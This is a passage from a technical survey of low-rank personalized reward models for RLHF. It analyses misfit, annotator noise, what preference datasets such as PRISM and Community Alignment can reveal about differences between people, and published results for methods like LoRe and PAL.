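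T also enters through the shared matrix, because misfit can tilt the fitted subspace away from the best one. It appears there under two square roots, so halving its contribution to the loss would require a T one-sixteenth the size. The bound also divides by ν, so it can get worse as the model gets closer to the truth. If the parameter changes had the 1/j² spectrum, T/N would fall from 0.39 at rank 1 to 0.24 at rank 2 and 0.10 at rank 5, but (1/ν)√(T/N) would rise from 1.0 to 3.2 and then 13. This increase seems to come from the proof, which allows for the largest tilt that a small k-th singular value permits, so the bound is a poor guide to choosing a rank.

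The methods differ in what they do about misfit:

| Method | Effect of misfit | Falls back to separate fits? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Not covered by the theorem | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Permanent error that depends on T and bᵢ | No |
| Negahban and Wainwright | Slower learning, no permanent error | No guarantee for individuals |
| Duan and Wang | Error δ until separate fits do better | Yes |
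| Tian and colleagues | Error h, plus an outlier term, until separate fits do better | Yes, including for outliers |

### How misfit reaches the policy

Suppose a rank-1 model assigns Ada's rewards to Ben and Cleo. On pairs 2 and 4, the reward differences are wrong by 1 for both, but neither loses anything, because the response with the higher modelled reward is at least as good for them as the other one. On pair 3, the modelled difference is 0, so the policy has no basis for choosing. If it picks at random, Ben and Cleo each get the worse response half the time and lose 2 when they do. Missing a dimension reduces reward most when the available responses differ mainly along that dimension.

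Training can make such responses more common. If humour hardly varied among the responses in the dataset, a reward model that ignored it would lose little accuracy on held-out comparisons. But a policy can produce responses that vary much more in how funny they are, and the reward model would not adjust their scores for whether each person likes humour.

Pessimism offers less protection when the true reward function isn't exactly low-rank, because it works only if the set of candidates includes that function. Park and colleagues include only low-rank reward functions, so their set can't contain it. As comparisons accumulate, the set shrinks around the best low-rank approximation, and the method becomes less cautious even though the approximation error stays the same. Liu and colleagues include every parameter matrix within a certain distance of the fitted one, whatever its rank. Their set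 can contain the true matrix, but only if the distance is large enough to allow for the misfit, which a developer won't know in advance.

### A new person outside the learned subspace

Dan cares only about humour. After he judged all four pairs, the predictions for him were even odds, which were useless but harmless. If he had judged fewer pairs, the predictions could have been worse.

Suppose Dan judges only pairs 1 and 4, many times each. Humour differs by 1 on both, so Dan picks the first response 73% of the time. A weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 1.5 on brevity reproduces this exactly. On pair 2, the same weights give a reward difference of 2, but Dan's true difference is −1. The model therefore predicts that Dan will choose the first response 88% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. A policy trained on these rewards would write short answers for someone who wants jokes. Checking the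 model against Dan's past choices would not reveal the error, because it fits them perfectly.

With randomly chosen comparisons, such coincidences tend to cancel out, but the part of a person's taste outside the subspace still acts as noise. Suppose a new person's deviation has squared length 1, a share u of which lies outside a five-dimensional subspace. After m comparisons, the error is roughly

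u + (5/m)(1 + u).

With m = 20 and a noise constant of 1, the error exceeds 1 once u passes 0.6, and beyond that point the shared reward would be better for the person. In the 1/j population, u averages 0.56 even for newcomers just like the people in the training data, which gives an error of 0.95. Shrinking the estimated weights towards the population average would limit the error, since weights equal to the average give the shared reward.

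### People who are too alike

People's deviations from the shared reward can have low rank and still be too small to be worth modelling. Suppose they have exactly rank 5 but a total size of V instead of 1. With 50 comparisons per person, estimating five dimensions still adds an error of 0.11, so the shared reward predicts better whenever V is below 0.11, even though the low-rank assumption holds exactly. When V is 0.11, people's reward differences typically deviate from the average by 0.33, enough to move the probability of a choice from 50% to 58%. With the noise constant of 4, the limit on V rises to 0.44, and a typical deviation moves the probability from 50% to 66%.

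The diversity condition also rules out differences that are large in total but small along one dimension. Each basis reward consists of 100 numbers. Even if we knew everyone's weights, the squared error in a basis reward, relative to its squared length, would be about 100/(50,000 × q), where q is the share of the total that its dimension carries. If five dimensions carry equal shares, the relative error is 0.01 for each. If one carries only 1%, its relative error is 0.2. At 0.1%, it is 2, so the estimate is mostly noise.

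This barely changes the average error, because ignoring a dimension that carries 0.1% of the total adds at most 0.001. But for a person whose whole deviation lies along that dimension, the estimated basis reward is close to random. The policy trained for this person is then optimized for features they never asked for, and might do worse than one trained on the shared reward. A guarantee for each individual therefore needs the diversity condition, though a guarantee for the average often doesn't.

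The bound from Liu and colleagues grows without limit as the k-th singular value approaches zero. Choosing a smaller k removes the k-th direction from the model, which then can't serve the people who care about that direction.

### Uneven noise that looks like taste

All the theorems for comparisons assume that the choice model is right. Park and colleagues, for instance, use the same function for everyone to turn reward differences into choice probabilities. Real annotators differ in how careful they are, and fitting a model that ignores this can make carelessness look like a difference in preferences.

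When people differ only in how consistently they follow one shared reward function, the reward matrix has rank 1, but its rows still differ from the average row. People who agree about every pair then seem to have individual preferences. A model with personal weights will predict their choice probabilities better than a single reward function does, but its held-out accuracy will be no higher because both models pick the same winner for every pair.

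Guessing distorts the matrix further. Suppose three people have the same true reward differences of 1, 2 and 4 on three pairs. One always answers carefully, one guesses at random 20% of the time and one guesses 40% of the time. If we infer the reward differences from their choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, we get this matrix:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never guesses | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
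| Guesses 20% of the time | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 |
| Guesses 40% of the time | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 |

Guessing shrinks large differences more than small ones, so the rows are not multiples of one another. The matrix has rank 3 and a spectrum of about 5.53, 0.45 and 0.01. Deviations from the average row account for 14% of the sum of squares, even though all three people have identical tastes.

If uneven noise only stretches or shrinks a person's rewards, it doesn't change a policy that picks the response with the highest reward. But RLHF usually also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, so the scale of the rewards matters. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses and the penalty has weight 1. The trained policy writes the better response 88% of the time if the rewards differ by 2, and 73% of the time if they differ by 1. An inconsistent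 annotator therefore gets a policy closer to the reference model than a consistent annotator with the same tastes does.

False dimensions can also displace real ones. In a model limited to five basis rewards, a dimension that separates careful from careless annotators may account for more of the variation in the data than a real taste that few people share. The model then drops the taste, and the policies for people who have it won't reflect it.

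## What preference datasets can reveal about differences between people

A developer needs more than a large number of choices to tell whether a disagreement reflects taste or carelessness, or whether people differ in a few ways or many. It also matters whether the dataset records who made each choice, how many choices each person made, whether several people judged the same pairs, and whether anyone judged a pair twice.

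### One percentage, three populations

Suppose 70% of the recorded choices on some pair favour response A over response B. Any of these populations would produce that figure:

- Everyone wavers and picks A 70% of the time.
- 70% of people always pick A and 30% always pick B.
- 40% of people always pick A. The other 60% have no preference and toss a coin because the form makes them choose.

If every choice comes from a different, anonymous person, the three datasets look the same no matter how many people take part. Personalization would not help in the first population, where everyone has the same reward function on this pair, but in the second it could satisfy the 30% who prefer B.

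Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much such data leave open. They score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and consider each person's average answer. Pooled choices determine the mean μ of these averages over the population, here 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. They do not determine τ, the variance of the averages between people, or α, the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. Every combination is possible that satisfies

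α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When μ = 0.4, τ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. It is 0 if everyone wavers equally, 0.84 if people split into two groups with firm, opposite preferences, and 0.24 in the population where 60% are indifferent.

Economists had already encountered this problem. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, showed that cross-sectional choices only partly determine how preference orderings are distributed in a population. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asked when an analyst can distinguish errors from a mixture of several preferences. Liang's positive result assumes that there are few preferences, which is the assumption in question for rewards.

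### A second choice by the same person

The three populations come apart once people judge the same pair twice:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| Firm camps of 70% and 30% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% firm, 60% indifferent | 42% | 30% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two columns equals τ/2. Repeating a question is not enough to estimate α, because people who answer at random give the same answers as people who are truly torn. Estimating α requires a form with a "no preference" option. The formula also assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, so people who remember their first answer and stick to it will look more decided than they are.

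Repeated answers from the same people on one pair show whether people differ on that pair. Rank depends on how differences on one pair covary with differences on others, so a dataset must also identify which choices on different pairs came from the same person. Suppose half the population picks the first response 88% of the time on each of two pairs, and the other half picks it 12% of the time. The first response is then chosen 50% of the time on each pair, but 39% of people pick it on both, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The noise in a person's two answers is independent, so it averages out over many people and leaves the covariance between the two pairs. A table of these covariances for all pairs has the same rank as people's deviations from the average, measured in choice probabilities instead of rewards. Repeated answers are needed only for the table's diagonal, which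 contains the variance on each pair.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the same idea to estimate how much reward differences vary between people. They prove that no M-estimator (a method that minimizes an average loss over the data, as most practical methods do) can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous choices, then show that two choices per person are enough. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices, and then enter the same pair twice. The model's prediction replaces a real repeated choice, so the estimate is only as good as the model's extrapolation from different pairs to identical ones.

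Someone who makes 19 choices supplies 171 linked pairs of choices, and someone who makes 67 supplies 2,211. A longer record from one person therefore provides many more linked pairs, and it also reduces the error in that person's estimated weights.

### Choosing among three responses

Showing people three responses instead of two makes it possible to learn how they differ, even if they are anonymous and each answers only once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider rewards that are linear in known features, with weights that vary from person to person. If half the population has weights β and the other half has −β, every pairwise comparison splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

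Choices among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have brevity scores of 4, 2 and 0, and half the people have a weight of 1 on brevity while the other half have a weight of −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model extended to three options, 44% pick the short response, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. Indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that, with enough variety in the features and unlimited people, one choice among three responses per person determines the whole distribution of weights. That distribution would also determine the rank of the deviations.

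*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the rewards of different responses follow a joint normal distribution. It shows that infinitely many covariance matrices fit any set of pairwise percentages, but only one fits the percentages for choices among three responses. The model doesn't separate lasting differences between people from passing moods, and the theorem assumes a covariance matrix of the highest possible rank, so it doesn't cover exact low rank. The amount of data it guarantees to be enough is also impractically large, because it contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the smallest probability of any ordering of three responses. Since γ can be at most 1/6, that factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸.

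Strong assumptions can take the place of richer data. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the separate preferences of two simulated annotators from comparisons that didn't record who made them. But the fitted model had the correct number of annotators and the correct rule for how they choose built in, and a developer wouldn't know either of these for real people.

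### Why a table of choices has the wrong spectrum

Even with identities, computing the singular values of the recorded choices does not give the spectrum of the reward matrix. Three things distort it.

Noise in people's choices can hide real differences between them. Suppose 100 people choose between two responses on each of 400 pairs by tossing a coin, and we record +1 for the first response and −1 for the second. Every reward difference is zero, yet the table has 100 singular values, spread between about 10 and 30. Now suppose the people fall into two camps that lean opposite ways on every pair. If they lean 60% to 40%, this pattern has a singular value of 40, well above the noise, but at 53% to 47% the value is only 12, too small to distinguish from the noise.

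If each person judges only 40 of the 400 pairs and the analyst enters zeros elsewhere, the singular value of the 60/40 pattern falls from 40 to 4, but the largest singular value of the noise falls only from 30 to 9.5, so the pattern is no longer visible. If no two people judge the same pair, every column has one entry. Copying that entry down its column completes the table with identical rows, so the data are consistent with perfect agreement. Other ways of filling the gaps give any rank up to the number of people.

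A dataset in which people judged different pairs can still be informative if we assume that rewards depend on features of the responses, because choices on different pairs then help estimate the same feature weights. But any rank found this way depends on the features, and differences between people are harder to separate from differences in what they were shown. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues had all their synthetic users judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had judged only responses written for that user, a single reward function that recognized such responses would have predicted everyone's choices.

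**The curve between rewards and choices.** The curve raised the rank only from 2 to 3 for Ada, Ben and Cleo, but it can raise the rank much more when people always choose the response with the higher reward. Suppose 100 people lie along a scale from liking short responses to liking long ones, and each of 100 pairs of responses has a threshold on that scale, above which people pick the longer response. The reward difference is a person's position minus the pair's threshold, so the matrix of reward differences has rank 2. The table of choices has rank 100. Its first two layers hold 81% of the sum of squares, and the remaining 19% could be mistaken for dozens of additional tastes.

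Cross-validation deals with much of this. The analyst hides some of the choices, fits models with 0, 1, 2 and more dimensions of deviation to the rest, and checks which model best predicts the hidden choices. The fit uses only the observed cells and passes rewards through the logistic curve, so neither the missing cells nor the curve inflates the rank. Eldagla and colleagues point out that the hidden choices must come from prompts not used in the fit. Otherwise the same responses appear in both the fitted and hidden choices, and a model can score well by memorizing which response tends to win. The rank that predicts best may still be lower than the true rank.

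The alternative, which psychologists call parallel analysis, is to compare the spectrum with that of shuffled data. The analyst randomly reassigns the choices within each column among the people who made them. This preserves each response's share of the votes but removes any relationship between one person's choices. Singular values that exceed nearly all those from shuffled tables reflect lasting differences between people. These differences need not be in taste, because carelessness and a habit of picking the first response also persist across a person's choices, and shuffling removes the patterns they create.

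Shuffling within a column requires overlap, since a column with one entry cannot be shuffled. Without overlap, researchers can reassign whole conversations to random people and refit the personalized model. Eldagla and colleagues ran a cruder check on their shared direction, in which they randomly flipped the labels of the pairs and refitted the direction. The new direction predicted no better than chance, which suggests that the original was not an artefact of the fitting. But scrambling the labels removes both shared and individual preferences, so this check cannot show whether people differ.

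### How the main datasets were collected

| Dataset | People | Judgements per person | People per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | Responses in their own conversations |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 (median) | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Responses to set prompts and their own |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | 20 | About 5,000 | Four responses to each of 60 prompts |
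| DICES-350 | 104 | 350 | 104 | Conversations, rated for safety |

**PRISM** has the widest reach. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 responses, each linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the dataset, reports that it spans 75 countries. It also reports that after the first turn, participants stayed with the model they had rated highest and scored two more responses from it at each turn. Later comparisons are therefore between two responses from the same model, which may differ little. Each prompt has only one annotator, so PRISM is close to the extreme case of one entry per column.

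*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces **Community Alignment**, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 66% of them not in English. Annotators picked the best of four responses, a kind of choice that suits the identification theorems. Annotators overlap on 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compute covariances between people's choices without relying on a model's features.

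The 15,000 people whom Eldagla and colleagues attribute to Community Alignment took part in a separate survey in the Community Alignment paper. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts, so the table of people by prompts is one-third full and about 5,000 people judged responses to each prompt. This design is the best suited to measuring a spectrum of those here that compare responses. Zhang and colleagues instead used it to score people on two dimensions chosen in advance from the World Values Survey: secular-rational versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival values.

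Scores varied substantially within every country, with most people near the middle. Some of that spread must be noise, because each score is based on about seven choices if the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions. People who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The other datasets are each strong in one respect:

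- **Reddit TL;DR** has very long individual records, at least for the five annotators in Park and colleagues' experiment.
- **MultiPref** has four annotations on every pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives its size as 10,461 pairs on 5,323 prompts, and notes that annotators also recorded how strong each preference was and how long they took.
- **DICES-350** has no gaps. As *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports, 123 people rated all 350 conversations, and 104 remained after the removal of unreliable raters. They judged the safety of conversations, though, and did not compare responses.
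- **Pick-a-Pic** covers images. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes more than 500,000 examples from a web application, with anonymized user IDs. Users type their own prompts, so the design doesn't bring two people to the same pair, but some left long records. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) took the 631 users with the most comparisons and could set aside 50 from each for testing.

DICES-350 would allow a factor analysis of a complete table of people by items, at least for safety ratings. No such analysis of people's preferences among responses appears to be well known. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) comes closest, using factor analysis to reduce 30 rating categories to four factors. Those factors show which categories' ratings are correlated. If everyone who found a response clear also found it trustworthy, clarity and trust would load on one factor, whether or not people agreed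 about which responses were clear.

### What the responses leave out

A preference dataset can reveal a difference in people's tastes only if its responses differ in the relevant way. To test how often they do, Zhang and colleagues drew four responses at a time from each of 21 language models, the way developers usually build preference datasets. On average, only 15% of these sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. When they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values in one go, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

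To measure the effect of this, they had GPT-4o choose between responses to PRISM's prompts according to one value at a time, then used four standard methods to steer a model towards that value. With PRISM's original responses, the models fine-tuned by all four methods beat the unmodified ones about as often as chance. With the deliberately varied responses, their win rates rose to around 70–90%. The experiment used no human preferences, so it shows only that the original responses carry little information about these values, however strongly people feel about them.

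Community Alignment uses deliberately varied responses. This design makes differences in what people value easier to find, and it also enlarges the singular values associated with those differences. The spectra of Community Alignment and PRISM could therefore differ even if the same people had supplied both datasets.

Variety alone isn't sufficient either. *One for All* (2022) derives how many comparisons per user it takes to locate every user and learn a shared measure of distance between items. It also gives degenerate arrangements of the items for which no set of comparisons would be enough, even if each comparison revealed the exact reward difference.

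### How often people disagree with others and with themselves

Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored both responses in each of 12,000 pairs, and found that annotators favoured different responses in 24% of the pairs. That count excludes pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. After dropping pairs with very long texts, *ResponseRank* found that 26% of MultiPref annotations were ties. A forced choice would have recorded all of these ties as preferences.

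Neither figure shows that people have different tastes. Three people with identical rewards who each pick the better response 91% of the time would not be unanimous on 25% of pairs. Saravanan and colleagues cite work that traces much disagreement to vague prompts, response style and refusals, and not just to annotators' mistakes. Some of those causes could produce lasting disagreement, as when one annotator always dislikes refusals and another doesn't mind them. Disagreement won't recur if it arises only because a vague prompt leaves everyone guessing.

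Repeated judgements would separate differences between people from inconsistency in each person's answers, but published measurements are scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The paper describes the answers marked "slightly better" as too inconsistent to use for testing.

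A rate of 68% puts a ceiling on what any reward model can achieve. If people are equally consistent on all pairs, they pick their favourite 80% of the time, and perfect knowledge of their rewards would predict 80% of their choices. If they are certain about some pairs and toss a coin on the rest, the ceiling is 68%. Any other mixture falls in between. (This ignores people who moved to "about the same" the second time, whom the study counts as inconsistent.)

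Two different annotators typically agree on about 65% of binary comparisons. If self-consistency is 68%, the gap is 3 points and τ is only 0.06, so nearly all disagreement would be noise. But this comparison is unreliable because the two figures come from different tasks. Sampling error alone also means that the true self-consistency could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and at 79% τ would be 0.28. Having a few hundred people judge a few dozen pairs twice would narrow this range considerably and cost little compared with collecting a new dataset.

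### Principal components without people

Some researchers look for the dimensions of preference in datasets that don't record who chose what. The best-known example is the Decomposed Reward Model of Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. They used 550,000 comparisons from a collection that combines human choices with choices made by GPT models. For each comparison they computed

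z = φ(chosen response) − φ(rejected response),

where φ here stands for a model's internal features, not for basis rewards. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the z vectors vary most. Luo and colleagues treat each direction as a reward function, which they call a head, and consider it with both signs. A model with 2,048 features yields 2,048 heads, of which they used the top 100.

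The method adapts to a new user by measuring each head's loss on a handful of that user's choices and giving more weight to heads with smaller losses. In the experiments, each user was an attribute from a benchmark, such as humour or scientific rigour, rather than a person, and was represented by comparisons labelled according to that attribute.

Single heads matched some attributes very well. With features from a small reward model, Gemma-2B-RM, one head correctly predicted 96% of the comparisons about humour, while an ordinary reward function fitted to the same data predicted 69%. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads using the test comparisons themselves, which inflates the result, but the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score only about 64% on a test of that size. With weights chosen from five examples per attribute, the combined heads averaged 90%, compared with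 71% for the single reward function.

Weighting 100 random heads in the same way reached 85%, about 70% of the improvement achieved with principal components. Most of the gain in this test therefore comes from having many heads and a few labelled examples to weight them. With features from a larger reward model, Llama3-8B-RM, the principal components reached 93%, the single reward function scored 84%, and random heads scored 82% or 88%, depending on how they were drawn.

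The argument for using principal components has a gap. Luo and colleagues approximate the Bradley–Terry objective for small rewards and conclude that the best reward direction is roughly an eigenvector of the covariance matrix of z. They don't specify the sign of one constant, which is negative (−¼). With that sign, and with the average of z set to zero as they assume, the best reward vector of a given length lies along the direction in which z varies *least*. The first component may still work well because a reward model's features presumably vary most along the direction that its training rewarded.

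The components also depend very little on anyone's choices. If the annotator had picked the other response, z would have become −z, but zzᵀ, from which the covariance matrix is built, would have stayed the same. For the four pairs that Ada, Ben and Cleo judged, the squared accuracy differences add up to 6, the squared brevity differences add up to 6, and the products of the accuracy and brevity differences add up to 0, no matter who chooses. Choices affect the components only if the analyst first subtracts the average of z. That average is the direction in which chosen responses tend to exceed rejected ones, so subtracting it removes the main evidence of a shared preference.

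Three copies of Ada would thus yield two components even though they agree on everything, because the responses differ in accuracy and brevity. A population in which some people prefer short responses and others prefer long ones would yield the same two. Luo and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads. That number depends on how the responses vary and which attributes the benchmarks contain, so it doesn't measure how many ways people differ.

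Similarly, a list of the reasons for people's preferences doesn't show how many dimensions people differ along. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that 21 categories of preference cover more than 90% of human preferences, because 50 raters, with 20 comparisons each, chose "other reasons" only 8% of the time. But the raters could all have given the 21 reasons in the same proportions, in which case their individual deviations would be zero, or they could have differed along just one or two combinations of the reasons.

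A principal component analysis can describe people only if each row of its data represents one person. Eldagla and colleagues propose computing the principal axes of the fitted individual deviations. These axes do not change when the basis rewards are remixed. The method requires knowing which annotator made each comparison, and the noise in each person's row carries over into the axes. PRISM has a median of 19 comparisons per person, compared with 4,096 features, so much of the variation between rows would come from which comparisons people happened to make.

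## Low-rank reward models fitted to human comparisons

Several teams have fitted low-rank reward models to preference data and reported that these models predict choices better than one shared reward function or earlier personalized methods. Most of the evidence about real people comes from the TL;DR and PRISM datasets. The gains on TL;DR are modest. The reported gain on PRISM is much larger but unreliable because of an error in preparing the data.

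### How each model restricts people's rewards

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, builds on Skywork, a pretrained reward model that computes 4,096 features e(x, y) for each prompt and response. LoRe leaves those features as they are and fits a matrix A with B rows, each of which turns the features into one basis reward. Person i's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · A e(x, y), with non-negative weights that sum to one.

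The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues has the same form, rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y), but the weights can take any value, and training adjusts the entire network behind φ instead of a single matrix. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google language model, with d outputs, one for each basis reward. They set d to 32 in most of their comparisons with other methods.

PAL looks different at first. Chen (2025), in *PAL*, starts from the *ideal point* model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Each person has a favourite point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. PAL puts that point at a weighted average of K *prototypes*, which are common to everyone:

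rᵢ(x, y) = −‖ f(x, y) − (wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + …) ‖².

Here f is a network that maps a response to a point in the space, the prototypes are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the weights are again non-negative and sum to one.

The difference between two squared distances is linear in the weights, even though each squared distance is not. Suppose the space is just length in hundreds of words, with prototypes at 2 and 10. A person who weights them equally has an ideal of 6, so a response of length 5 gets a reward of −1 and one of length 9 gets −9, a difference of 8. The difference would be −9 − (−49) = 40 for someone at the first prototype and −25 − (−1) = −24 for someone at the second, and these also average to 8. PAL with K prototypes therefore produces a matrix of reward differences with rank at most K, like LoRe with K basis rewards. In both models the individual deviations have at most K − 1 dimensions,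 because the weights sum to one.

Shared low-rank adaptation is the exception because it restricts the rank of parameter changes, not the rank of people's rewards. Liu and colleagues set the rank of these changes to 32 and adapted only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. Each person still has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters of their own for a single 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix.

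### Results on TL;DR

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the five most active annotators, with 1,238 held-out comparisons from each. With the language model Llama-3 8B, the method predicted 74.65% of the held-out choices, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. With the older GPT-J 6B, it predicted 66.93%, compared with 66.13%.

If two models disagree on 15% of the 6,190 test comparisons, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.5 points. The gain of 1.4 points is then probably real, but the gain of 0.8 may be luck, especially since each is the best result from three versions of the method. The versions differ in how long the model trains on everyone's pooled choices before the personal matrices separate. A short warm-up worked best with Llama-3, and two full passes through the pooled data worked best with GPT-J. The version with no pooled training was best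 with neither model, which suggests that much of what is worth learning about these annotators is common to all five. The test included no unseen users.

Bose and colleagues used more annotators and less data from each. They took the 40 annotators with at least 50 comparisons, split them at random into 20 seen and 20 unseen users, and drew 100 or 150 comparisons from each seen user to fit the basis. They then used 50 comparisons from each unseen user to fit the weights. The table gives the average held-out accuracy, in percent, over 20 random splits.

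| | Seen (100 each) | Unseen (100 each) | Seen (150 each) | Unseen (150 each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, not refitted | 56.3 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| One shared reward | 60.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| PAL | 64.1 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 65.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

LoRe did best in every column, but its lead over the shared reward on unseen users fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the seen users supplied 50% more comparisons. The shared reward improved by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5. Collecting more data doesn't make people's preferences more alike, so much of the lead at 100 comparisons was probably due to a poorly fitted shared reward.

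The remaining 2.4 points could have the same cause. The shared reward in this comparison is a linear function of Skywork's 4,096 features, and LoRe's reward would be too if everyone had the same weights. The shared reward could therefore also capture anything LoRe learned about the average person. LoRe's lead must come from either the individual weights or the fitting procedure, for example if one procedure overfits less. Giving every user the average weights and measuring accuracy again would separate the two explanations, but the published tables don't include that test.

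The results also don't show that the fitted model had low rank. Bose and colleagues chose B by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, and the first version of the paper doesn't report which values they selected. With 20 seen users, a B of 20 or more doesn't restrict the rank.

Chen reports that on TL;DR, PAL was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for seen users and 36% more accurate for unseen users, with a hundredth of the parameters. The two methods were nearly equal on seen users, and the 36% mainly reflects how badly the earlier method did on unseen users. It doesn't measure a gain over a single shared reward. In Bose and colleagues' runs, PAL beat a shared reward on unseen users by 4.9 points with 100 comparisons per seen user, but trailed it by half a point with 150.

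For images, Chen reports that PAL beat the best earlier method by 2.5% on version 2 of Pick-a-Pic, with 156 times fewer learned parameters. PAL could have achieved this gain by better modeling what makes an image attractive to everyone, without capturing any differences between people.

### Why new users require many raters

The theorem of Barreto and colleagues concerns predictions for people outside the training data, and it shows that longer records from the same few raters are no substitute for more raters. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from a population, make n comparisons each. A given reward model has some average loss on these comparisons and some average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

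(1/3m) · [ g + √( g² + 18·g·m·(V₁/n + V₂) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ is the variance of the loss across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V₂ is the variance of people's average losses. Increasing the number of comparisons per rater, n, shrinks only the V₁ term, so the bound levels off above zero. The bound falls to zero as the number of raters, m, grows, even if each rater makes a single comparison.

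For example, suppose the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, V₁ is 0.1, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 5%. With 20 raters, as in the TL;DR dataset, the bound is 0.15 even if each rater makes infinitely many comparisons. With 643 raters who make four comparisons each, it is 0.02.

The error here stays above zero because 20 people are only a sample of the population, though the upper bound alone doesn't prove this. Unlimited data from those 20 people would give their average loss exactly, but that average would still typically differ from the population's by √(V₂/m), or about 0.02. For 643 people with four comparisons each, the corresponding figure is 0.007.

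For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different rater. Barreto and colleagues note that this may not be feasible. It would also defeat the purpose of a low-rank model, because learning how people's tastes vary together requires more than one comparison per person. The theorem concerns how closely a given model's training loss matches its loss on the population, not how to find a good basis.

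The raters in the main experiments were either simulated or other reward models. The simulated raters judged 60,829 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts and responses, and each liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities, such as length or the number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, a model with 32 reward features predicted about 70% of their choices. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in training.

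Adapting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model was no better than not adapting it. Barreto and colleagues suggest that features learned from pooled choices don't capture how people differ. If they are right, this is a problem for LoRe, which relies on such features. But the adaptation may instead have failed because ten comparisons are too few to set the roughly 2,000 weights in the last layer of a model this size.

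Barreto and colleagues also used eight public reward models, each trained on human preferences, in place of groups of people. They trained on comparisons from seven of the models and treated the eighth as a new rater, fitting its weights from 50 comparisons. The reward-feature model matched or beat a shared reward in most cases. Two choices limit what this shows about people. They removed every pair on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the remaining data contain more disagreement than usual. They also used only seven raters in training, so the test couldn't have failed for lack of low-rank structure.

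### The published results on PRISM

PRISM has the many raters that the theorem calls for, but little data from each. After leaving out participants with fewer than six conversations, Bose and colleagues had 643 seen and 643 unseen users. Half of each person's conversations went into fitting, which came to fewer than four comparisons per person. The paper gives these accuracies, in percent:

| | Seen users | Unseen users |
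|---|---|---|
| Skywork, not refitted | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| One shared reward | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 |

LoRe beats the shared reward by ten points on unseen users, the largest such gain that any of these methods has reported with real people. A gain this large would be surprising even if the data had no known problems.

We can estimate how different people would have to be. If reward differences follow a normal distribution, a model's held-out accuracy is about

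½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

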